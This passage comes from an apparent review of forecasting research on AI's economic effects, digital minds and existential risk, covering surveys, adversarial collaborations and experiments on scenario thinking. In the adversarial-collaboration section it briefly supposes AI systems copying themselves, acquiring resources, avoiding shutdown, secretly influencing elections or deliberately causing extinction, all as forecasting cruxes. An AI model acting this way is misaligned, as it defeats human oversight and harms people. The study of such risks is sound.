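Karger and colleagues had to discard some answers as incoherent. They had not asked for a range under slow and moderate progress combined, so they inferred one from each person's other answers. For some people, the inferred variance was negative, which is impossible. These people had typically given rapid progress a high probability and a large effect, but a narrow overall range. The proportion discarded for economists was 11–21% according to the paper's text, but 6–16% according to its detailed table. Among the public, it reached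 42% for one question. These people's forecasts depend unusually heavily on the scenario, so excluding them may make disagreement about AI progress look less important than it is.

The sample is another weakness. Of the 4,866 economists and AI specialists invited, 147 (3%) finished the survey, and 121 of those met the criteria for inclusion. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, which lowered the economists' median for participation in 2050 under rapid progress from 58% to 55%. That correction is almost as large as the effect of assuming rapid progress.

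What participants saw on the screen may also have affected their answers. They read the average scenario probabilities from an earlier expert survey before giving their own, which could have reduced disagreement about AI progress. The growth question came with a prominent chart of past growth, and Karger and colleagues say this may have kept forecasts too close to history.

A second set of answers comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year project in which researchers survey AI experts, superforecasters and the public every month. In February 2026, 54 economists and 177 other experts on the panel answered a shorter version of the same questions. The economists' median probability of rapid progress was 20%, twice as high as in the main survey, but their median forecast for overall growth up to 2030 was still 2.5%. This fits the finding that economists' growth forecasts depend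 little on how likely they consider rapid progress. Different people took part in the two surveys, so the comparison does not show anyone changing their mind.

The panel also included 51 computer scientists, a group the main survey had left out. Under rapid progress, their median forecast for growth up to 2030 was 5%, compared with 3% for the panel's economists. Half of them expected labour force participation in 2050 to be 50% or lower. The amount of disagreement that remains under a shared scenario therefore depends partly on who takes part.

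Nobody can yet say which group is more accurate about 2030 or 2050. Karger and colleagues also collected forecasts of inflation, unemployment, growth and the revenue of the leading AI company in 2026. Researchers could soon check whether the people who did well on these questions had different expectations for the long run.

### From answers to reasons

Participants in the survey worked alone and never had to defend a forecast to someone who disagreed, as they might in a workshop. In October 2024, about 30 economists, AI policy experts and professional forecasters met in Boston for Threshold 2030, a two-day workshop organised by Convergence Analysis, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute. The organisers assigned three scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030. Participants described how each would affect the economy, drew diagrams of causes and effects, and worked on questions that forecasters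 could use to track the changes.

Such diagrams can show where two people's causal models differ, which a median cannot. The workshop produced ideas about possible cruxes, but it provides no evidence on convergence or accuracy. The organisers did not measure whether participants' forecasts moved closer together, and no comparison group discussed the same questions without scenarios.

Official statistics will eventually show how much the economy grew, but no such statistic exists for the policy questions that Karger and colleagues also asked. A job guarantee for everyone was supported by 57% of the public and 14% of economists, although both groups expected it to raise labour force participation by one or two percentage points. Their growth forecasts were also similar. Some economists thought the jobs would be unproductive, so the disagreement is partly factual, but the forecasts alone do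 not explain a fourfold difference in support.

### Forecasts about digital minds

Questions about digital minds are harder still, because people can disagree about whether the predicted event has happened. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The participants considered only systems whose capacity for welfare, meaning how well or badly life can go for them, is at least roughly that of a typical human.

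The median participant gave a 90% probability that computers can in principle have subjective experience, and 73% that someone will eventually create a digital mind. The median probabilities by date were:

| Created by | Median probability |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

Caviola and Saad recruited some of their respondents through research groups that study digital minds, and they warn that people who consider the subject important are probably overrepresented. Still, they cite a larger survey in which the median estimate among both AI researchers and the US public was a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2050. These very different groups might agree because they share evidence, or because both tend to choose a round date a few decades away.

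For most of the remaining questions, participants had to assume that the first digital mind is an AI system built by machine learning and that it exists by 2040. The median participant expected digital minds together to have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of the first one. The median participant also expected 10% of digital minds to be designed mainly for social contact with people, but about a third of participants expected a majority to be.

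A more detailed scenario could help with that last disagreement, because the answer depends on what customers want and what companies can profitably sell. Shiller used the same factors to estimate the number of virtual friends and office workers. Participants also split over whether companies will create digital minds deliberately or as a by-product, and over whether the rights of such minds will become a major political issue within ten years. Historians could later settle both questions, at least roughly, if they agreed that digital minds existed.

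The survey found no consensus on whether life will be good or bad for digital minds, although opinion leaned slightly towards good. Optimists expected developers to design the minds for well-being, or the minds to modify themselves. Pessimists pointed to mistreatment and possible suffering during training. Knowing what companies will build would settle only part of this disagreement. Suppose two people agree that a billion copies of an accounting program will be running in 2042, and agree on their price, working hours and effect on wages, but one believes the copies suffer whenever they are corrected and the other believes they feel nothing. More economic detail would not narrow this disagreement, because the two people have different theories of what produces experience.

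Such theories also affect which kinds of system count as digital minds. Participants considered brain simulations the most likely to be capable of experience in principle, ahead of machine-learning systems. Someone who thinks only a brain-like structure can produce experience could accept every forecast about the technology and still predict that no digital mind will exist in 2050. Shiller's definition avoids this problem, but only by leaving out the capacity for experience, which Caviola and Saad were asking about.

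Researchers can at least score forecasts of what people will believe. Caviola and Saad's participants expected a substantial part of the public to accept that digital minds exist within ten years of the first one, and expected society to be divided over it. Opinion polls could test both predictions. Participants also expected the public to greatly underestimate digital minds' capacity for welfare, but testing that would also require an independent measure of that capacity.

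People who agree that a digital mind has experiences might still disagree about what they owe it. Participants expected moderate public support for protecting digital minds from harm within a decade, and much less for giving them full civil rights. They had mixed views on whether a ban on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good, but leaned slightly in favour. Supporters wanted more time to prepare, while opponents feared that after a ban the first digital minds would arrive when more was at stake. A scenario could help the two sides compare those risks, but it could not help them weigh the welfare of digital minds against the interests of humans.

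## Structured debates between opposed forecasters

In 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran two projects in which people with opposed views argued about the future while researchers recorded whether their forecasts changed. The debates about AI were mainly about whether it would destroy humanity, not how it would affect growth or wages. But participants kept returning to how fast AI would improve and how quickly society would adopt it, questions that also divide economists.

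### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and domain experts, made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Over four stages, they wrote forecasts and reasons and refined both in teams. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, says the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

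The institute could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so it used *reciprocal scoring* for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other superforecasters and experts, and the closest predictions scored highest. People who scored well tended to give lower estimates of risk. The superforecasters outscored the experts, but only because they were better at predicting one another. They belong to a small community that has discussed forecasts for years, so their scores may reflect familiarity with one another more than insight into the future.

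*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), the tournament report, describes "minimal convergence of beliefs" among the participants. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

After the tournament, the institute asked some of the participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, or that transform the world as profoundly as such systems would. The table gives the median probabilities of extinction.

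| | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

Under the shared assumption about AGI, the gap between the groups grew from 1.8 to 5 percentage points, but the ratio between their forecasts fell by a third. Extending the forecasts by a century narrowed the ratio much more. The comparison is rough because only 23 experts answered and the later questions did not define extinction precisely.

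### How the near-term forecasts scored

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute reports that both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what happened. The first three rows are standard tests of language models, covering competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and reading comprehension.

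| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad result favours the experts' view over the superforecasters' by almost 4 to 1. All four results favour the experts, but they are much weaker evidence than four independent tests would be, because all four came from the same burst of progress in language models.

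Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts may have expected more technological change of every kind, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule. So in this tournament, combining the forecasts of people who disagreed improved accuracy more than identifying the better group would have.

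Participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on any of the long-term risks, although the institute had hoped to use short-run scores to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

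### Eight weeks of argument

Critics of the tournament suspected that the participants had not engaged with one another enough, or that nobody had made the case for AI risk well. The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023, an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The institute published the results in March 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues.

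The sceptical side consisted of nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned side consisted of eleven AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them. The sceptics read a set of texts on AI risk and questioned outside specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, where both had to summarise the other's view and look for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

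The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

The gap in points shrank by a fifth, but the debate may have contributed little. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously, a shift that took place outside the project, soon after GPT-4's release. Another cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose, which could have come from the debate. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them (a sixth increase only corrected a typo), and their average fell even though their median rose. The project had no comparison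 group that followed the same news without debating.

### How to score a crux

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour. Nearly all concerned events that might happen by 2030. For each event, participants estimated how likely it was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated how likely each person must think a catastrophe would be if the event did not happen.

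Rosenberg and colleagues gave every question two scores. The *value of information* measures how much a person should expect the answer to change their own forecast. The *value of discrimination* measures how much two people should expect the answer to narrow the gap between their forecasts. If it is negative, they should expect the gap to widen.

One of the best cruxes for narrowing the gap was whether, by the end of 2030, METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The table shows the forecasts of the pair with the median score on this question, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael.

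| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To work out the expected gap, the researchers need one probability for the finding. They combine Blake's and Yael's into 22.2%, using the geometric mean of the odds. The expected gap is then

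0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

That is one point less than today's gap, or a reduction of nearly 5%. (The official score of 5.35% measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale.)

The effect is small partly because consistent forecasters can't expect evidence to move them in a particular direction. If they did, they should already have moved. Yael's two conditional forecasts, weighted by the 31.5% probability Yael gives the finding, average 22.9%, which is Yael's current forecast. Blake's conditional forecasts likewise average to Blake's current forecast. If both had given the finding the same probability, the expected gap in percentage points would equal today's gap. All the expected narrowing comes from their disagreement about whether evaluators will find these abilities.

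A strong crux therefore needs two people who disagree about whether something will happen but agree about what it would mean. In an invented example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both consider extinction very likely if AI causes an economic explosion by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, so finding out whether the explosion happens would resolve nearly all of their disagreement. Blake and Yael are far from agreeing on what the evidence would mean, because Blake sees almost no additional risk even if evaluators find the dangerous abilities.

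Blake was unusually unmoved. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% after such a finding, but thought the finding had only a 1% chance of occurring. Very low forecasts limit how far any question can be expected to move them, since someone at 0.1% cannot give more than a 10% chance to ending up above 1% without contradicting themselves. Most of the expected convergence would come from 2030 passing without such a finding, which should make the concerned group worry less.

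Other questions would push the sides apart. One was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030. If they did, concerned participants would become much less worried, but the median sceptic's view would not change. Both sides considered this unlikely. In the more likely outcome, the researchers would not halve their estimates, the concerned participants would grow slightly more worried and the gap would widen. The sceptics' most informative question was whether other *superforecasters* would change their minds.

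Economic growth also turned out to be a poor crux. Whether US growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 made no difference to the median forecaster on either side. The groups disagreed more about whether the world economy would grow by over 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned group's median probability was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. But even within each group, participants disagreed about how such growth would affect the chance of catastrophe. Ten of the 22 thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. Some reasoned that an AI powerful enough to produce such growth would be dangerous, others that people must have learned to control the AI if it was doing so much useful work. An economic model that settled the growth question might therefore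 not narrow the dispute about risk.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested each crux separately, so they do not know how participants would react if several surprising things happened together. Another project at the institute, called Conditional Trees, uses AI experts' forecasts to arrange such questions in order. The first question in a tree might be whether the evaluators find dangerous abilities. If they do, the next question could be whether governments restrict the models, and if the evaluators find none, it could be whether AI has begun to write its own successors. Each path through the tree is a short scenario with a probability attached and a forecast at the end. Two people who fill in the same tree can see whether they disagree about the probabilities along the way or the forecasts at the ends. Choosing the questions is difficult because ten yes-or-no questions in a row give 1,024 paths.

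### A dispute about speed

At one participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms. These included extinction, AI halving the human population, and AI lowering people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10. The two sides were much closer on these questions.

| Median probability of severe harm from AI | Sceptics | Concerned |
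|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The gap between the two groups' medians is about 27 points before 2100 and 10 points over the whole thousand years. The concerned group expected the danger to come this century if it came at all, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole.

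The sceptics also expected AI to become very capable. They gave a median probability of 90% that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking by 2100, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88%. But the groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

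The sceptics expected such a long delay for several reasons. Important tasks might still need people after AI had mastered most others, as happened with self-driving cars. Robots might lag far behind software, and useful training data might run out. Society might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant. The first two reasons closely resemble Jones's argument about weak links and the dispute over physical work in the growth models, so the two debates may share a crux about how long the last few tasks will still need people.

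The two groups disagreed about more than speed. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.02%. The thousand-year question combines extinction with milder harms, so two people can give similar answers while expecting very different disasters. Three of the eleven sceptics also said AI would *never* displace humans in the sense described. Similar forecasts for the year 3023 are weak evidence of a shared view, since participants could make them without ever being tested on them.

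Still, a difference of four centuries matters for anyone writing a scenario. A story that opens in 2045, with AI already running the economy, begins after the period the two groups disagree about. Sceptics could accept everything in it as a description of 2450. To engage the dispute, the writer would have to describe the years leading up to that economy, with dates for when robots take over physical work and when governments let AI make decisions.

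### Why the disagreement survived

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the two sides had engaged with each other. In a final survey, each side's summary of the other's arguments mostly matched what the other side had written. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things have to go *right* for humanity to survive. Three members of the concerned group were also dissatisfied with the sceptics. Some misunderstanding therefore probably remained, but it is hard to believe that it explains a gap of more than a hundredfold.

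Different expectations for the next few years also explain little of the disagreement. The groups disagreed about many events before 2030, but their forecasts remained far apart even when they assumed the same event. For example, if evaluators find the dangerous abilities, the groups' medians are 1% and 25%. Economists in the 2026 survey similarly forecast different growth even when they assumed the same AI progress.

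That leaves deeper differences in how people think about the future. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. Each side had heard the other's prior but had not adopted it. Judging by their favourite cruxes, they also differed about whom to trust, since each side would learn most from a change of mind among its own people. The researchers leave open how much of this trust is reasonable deference and how much is loyalty or motivated thinking.

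The concerned group was also more willing than the sceptics to trust long chains of argument. Sceptics objected that extinction requires many steps, each of which could fail, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. One reader of the summary suggested that this difference might come from what each side was predicting rather than from temperament, since anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory of why it will happen, while someone who predicts continuity can point to the record. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that the concerned group's argument is not good enough.

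Forecasters on either side can make the outcome they doubt look unlikely by listing the many steps it requires, whether five things that must go wrong for disaster or five that must go right for survival. Which list seems natural depends on what a person expects by default, so counting the steps does not settle the disagreement.

This creates a problem for people who write detailed scenarios. When concerned participants summarised the sceptics' best arguments, one listed the "lack of very concrete story for everybody dying", and another wrote that a story showing how a catastrophe could happen is "not a good basis for a probabilistic forecast". A more detailed scenario would answer the first complaint but make the second worse. Sceptics who read one may fairly see it as another long chain of events and lower their forecast.

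Shorter scenarios whose first steps people can soon check may work better. The sceptics said that demonstrations would change their views, for instance if AI were caught secretly influencing an election or if AI systems killed growing numbers of people in two separate incidents. If a scenario names such events in advance, sceptics can watch for them without first accepting the rest of the scenario.

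### What has changed people's minds

Scientists who collaborate with their opponents can run an experiment to see who was right, which forecasters of 2100 cannot do, but few change sides even so. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and about 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group said they had learned when their own theory holds and when their opponent's does.

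No respondent said the results favoured their opponent over themselves, and five complained that their opponent had not changed their views enough. The true rate of persuasion may be even lower, because all the respondents came from projects that were finished or nearly finished, and nobody who had abandoned one replied. But almost all the respondents would take part in such a project again, and most thought the work was better than their usual research. Isch and colleagues conclude that these projects add nuance to a debate more often than they produce a winner. The outcome was similar for AI risk, where participants came to understand their disagreement better but barely changed their forecasts.

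An hour-long event at Harvard in March 2026 shifted people's views much more. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a short talk that advanced AI threatens human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after. The average probability they gave to extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from about 51% to 57%.

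| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before the event, people's estimates did not depend noticeably on how much they knew about the subject. Afterwards, the newcomers' estimates were higher than those of the people who knew most. The event persuaded part of the audience and so created a new disagreement. The expert figure comes from two people, so it shows little more than that their estimates did not rise. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience chose to attend and may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who is one of the study's two authors. No second audience heard a talk from the other side, and the newcomers' greater confidence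 afterwards is not evidence of their accuracy.

Arguments move people who have not heard them before. This fits the adversarial collaboration of 2023, in which the sceptics and concerned participants had already heard most of the arguments. Events may matter more for people in that position. Patel, for example, gave AI's progress in mathematics as a major reason for moving his forecast forward to 2030. He had already discussed the case for slow progress at length with Erdil in 2025. One person's account of his own reasons is weak evidence, and he may have needed the earlier arguments to see why progress in mathematics should matter for other fields.

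Participants in the 2023 project had considered a similar development: AI solving novel mathematical problems by 2030. The sceptics thought this more likely than the concerned group did (20% against 10%). But the median sceptic would have put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it did not. News can lead a forecaster to expect powerful AI sooner but barely change their view of the danger.

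## Experiments on scenarios and judgement

The 2023 debates about AI risk had no comparison group. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to work with or without scenarios. Most of their studies concern world events a few months away, business decisions or students' coursework, and have little to do with AI. These experiments are still the most direct evidence on whether scenarios improve judgement.

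### Training forecasters to think in scenarios

In 2011, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, started a tournament in which five university teams competed to forecast world events. One team, the Good Judgment Project, made the best forecasts two years in a row and called its top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters". The team, whose members included the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, also ran experiments inside the tournament.

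*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years. In the first year, the team randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each kind of training took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. It also warned them not to predict too much change, and not to give competing outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Probability training taught them to start from how often similar events (a *comparison class*) had happened, to average several estimates and to beware of overconfidence.

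Forecasters then answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The team used a version of the Brier score that counts the error on both "yes" and "no". It runs from 0 to 2, and someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.50. For questions that stayed open for at least a month, the table gives simple averages for people who worked alone, people who could see others' forecasts and people in teams.

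| When people made the forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Last week | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Mellers and colleagues found that scenario training improved accuracy, and that probability training improved it more, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions people chose. In the unadjusted scores above, scenario training helped mainly in the first week, when forecasters had the least news to go on. That pattern is mildly encouraging for long-run questions, but the groups may have picked different questions.

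*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed the first year, counting only people who had tried more than 30 questions. The average score was 0.42 without training and 0.38 with either kind of training. On a yes-or-no question, this is roughly the difference between giving the eventual outcome a 54% chance and giving it a 56% chance. Both analyses favour scenario training over none, but whether probability training is better than scenario training depends on which forecasters the researchers count.

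From the second year, the team merged the two kinds of training. Over three years, people who took the merged course scored 12%, 6% and 7% better than those who did not. These results cannot show how much the scenario part contributed. In the fourth year, trained forecasters marked which principles lay behind each of their written explanations. Forecasts that relied on comparison classes were the most accurate. Those that relied on "wildcards, accidents, and black swans", perhaps the closest item to scenario thinking, were about as accurate as the trained group's other forecasts. This is only weak evidence, because people may have used comparison classes mostly on easier questions.

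Working in a team helped more than scenario training did. In the middle weeks of a question, untrained people scored 0.33 in teams and 0.40 alone (lower is better), and scenario-trained people working alone also scored 0.40. Mellers and colleagues credit the teams' exchange of news articles and reasons. This result is more hopeful for discussion than those of the debates about AI risk, but the questions stayed open for only 102 days on average, and team members had fresh news to share every week.

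Participants in these trials learned a way of thinking, were warned about its risks, and decided for themselves when to use it. None of them read a finished scenario about the future, so the trials provide little evidence about the effect of reading *The Age of Em* or a published story about AI.

### Planners with a thirty-year horizon

Transport planners have to choose roads, railways and ports that people will use for decades. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) ran scenario workshops at three US transport agencies. The agencies chose executives, government planners and other specialists to take part because of their knowledge.

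Before each workshop, each expert said whether the agency should make particular investments, with the next 30 years in mind. In the first two workshops, they also said how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of three or four written scenarios, keeping the mix of professions similar across groups. Each group discussed its own scenario in the morning, voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it, and answered the original questions again. In the afternoon, all the groups met, compared their scenarios and answered the questions a third time.

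In the second workshop, the experts' average confidence was 81.1% before they considered the scenarios and 81.4% after they had considered all of them. They revised either their recommendation or their confidence in 69% of cases, but the average barely changed because the increases and decreases in confidence cancelled out.

After the morning session, experts who changed their judgement of an investment mostly moved towards what their group had found in its scenario. When the group had found the investment useful, 63% of the changes were in its favour, and when the group had found it wasteful, 69% were against it. A good result in one possible future is some reason to build a port, but the scenario came with no evidence that this future was likely. The experts had also just watched their colleagues vote, so they may have been following the group. Phadnis and colleagues had no comparison group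 that met and voted without a scenario, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice for their actual plans.

Experts who started out most confident changed about 36% of their judgements after reading one scenario, compared with roughly three-quarters for everyone else. Part of this difference comes from the scale, since someone who is already certain cannot become more certain. But people who argue publicly about the long run tend to be confident, so a scenario may affect them less than it affects other readers.

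At the third workshop, experts chose between plans that named specific projects and plans that left more room to adapt. The share of choices for the least flexible plan fell from 65% to 50% after the experts had considered several scenarios. But the study does not show that the flexible plans were better.

Phadnis and colleagues summarise two earlier experiments with students that produced opposite results on confidence. In 1993, Paul Schoemaker had MBA students work through scenarios on business questions they had chosen themselves, such as profit margins. The students became less confident, widening the ranges around their forecasts. In 1996, Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates for forecasts about 50 years ahead, including the murder rate in Chicago and the world's population. Those who used scenarios were more confident than a control group.

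Schoemaker had no control group, and his students knew more about their questions. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) noticed another difference, which is that people had written their own scenarios in the studies where confidence fell, but researchers had supplied them in the studies where it rose. People may find their own scenarios more plausible and take the uncertainty in them more seriously. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the transport experts received ready-made scenarios and their average confidence hardly changed.

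### Experiments in which scenarios did harm

The clearest evidence of harm comes from a classroom experiment on sales forecasts. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental*, showed 68 business students 20 weeks of sales for each of six phones and tablets. The students forecast the next week's sales and then divided a factory's capacity of 750 units among the products. One group saw only the sales charts. The other two also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, written in mild language for one group and strong language for the other. For one phone, the optimistic scenario described praise from reviewers and customers, and the pessimistic one described a dispute with a supplier.

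| | Average forecast error (units) | Expected sales from the production plan (units) |
|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 16.9 | 665 |
| Mild scenarios | 24.3 | 628 |
| Strong scenarios | 23.4 | 643 |

The sales figures varied randomly around an average of 125, so the best forecast was always 125. Ordinary forecasting software had an average error of 10.7. The students mistook random changes for trends. For the steadier products, students without scenarios raised their forecasts by about 1.1 units for every unit that the last week's sales were above the product's average, and students with scenarios raised theirs by about 1.5 units. Goodwin and colleagues think that students who saw sales rise paid attention to the optimistic scenario and discounted the pessimistic one, and that students who saw sales fall did the reverse.

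The scenarios also did not make the students less overconfident, although they were meant to draw attention to extreme outcomes. Students who read them still rated their usefulness for forecasting at about 4.3 out of 5. Participants' satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a scenario workshop has improved their judgement.

This experiment was a hard test for scenarios because the stories contained no information about the figures. News of a supplier dispute might matter in a real company, but here it could only mislead. Still, each student had two opposing stories, and anyone who gave them equal weight would have stayed close to the average.

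Tetlock had reported a different kind of harm among political experts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked the experts to imagine many ways in which Canada might break up or the Japanese economy might develop. Before the exercise, the probabilities they gave to the competing outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. Caplan summarised these exercises on Econlib (2006).

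Each future seemed more likely to the experts as they filled in its details, but they did not lower their probabilities for the others. Dividing every probability by 1.58 would bring the total to 100% and reduce a 30% chance to 19%, but it would still leave too much weight on the futures the exercise had made most vivid. The exercise made the experts less accurate as well as inconsistent, because they also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen.

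The experts most affected were "foxes" who specialised in the subject. Tetlock calls people foxes if they draw on many ideas and are willing to doubt their own, and "hedgehogs" if they explain most things with one big theory. Foxes usually forecast better, but in these exercises their openness led them to take seriously far-fetched possibilities that hedgehogs dismissed. This is a problem for scenario workshops, since open-minded specialists are the obvious people to invite.

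Caplan concluded that scenario consultants are overconfident about their own method, which they offer as a cure for overconfidence. The later tournament supports a milder view, because forecasters became more accurate after scenario training that included a warning about probabilities that add up to more than 100%. The team did not test the same training without the warning, so it is unknown whether the warning caused the improvement.

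### Imagining one outcome and explaining several

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Those who had imagined a Carter victory were more likely to predict one. Carroll proposed that people judge an event's probability partly by how easily it comes to mind, and that imagining a result had made it easier to picture. Unlike the conjunction fallacy, this effect does not require a chain of events.

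Derek Koehler, who reviewed such studies in 1991, suggested that the effect comes from temporarily accepting the outcome as true. People who do this look for evidence that fits it and interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour, and they do not fully return to their earlier view when the exercise ends. Someone who works out wages in an em economy might therefore become more convinced that ems will arrive, although the calculation provides no evidence that they will. Researchers who use conditional forecasts face a similar risk. If they ask what would happen under rapid AI progress before asking how likely that progress is, they may overestimate its likelihood.

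In 1995, Edward Hirt and Keith Markman tested a way to reduce bias in predictions. People who explained why one outcome might happen were more likely to predict it. This bias shrank when they also had to explain another outcome, even one that was not the opposite of the first. Considering a second possibility seems to have prompted them to think of more on their own. Explaining an implausible alternative had little effect.

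Newby-Clark and colleagues found that people may reject an alternative because they don't like it. They asked 78 students to write a best-case, worst-case or realistic scenario for finishing an assignment, and then to predict when they would finish. The realistic scenarios closely resembled the best-case ones. Students who wrote a worst case rated its plausibility at 4.2 out of 10, and their final predictions were no more cautious than the other students'. No student expected to miss the deadline, but 20% missed it among those whose finishing times the researchers could check.

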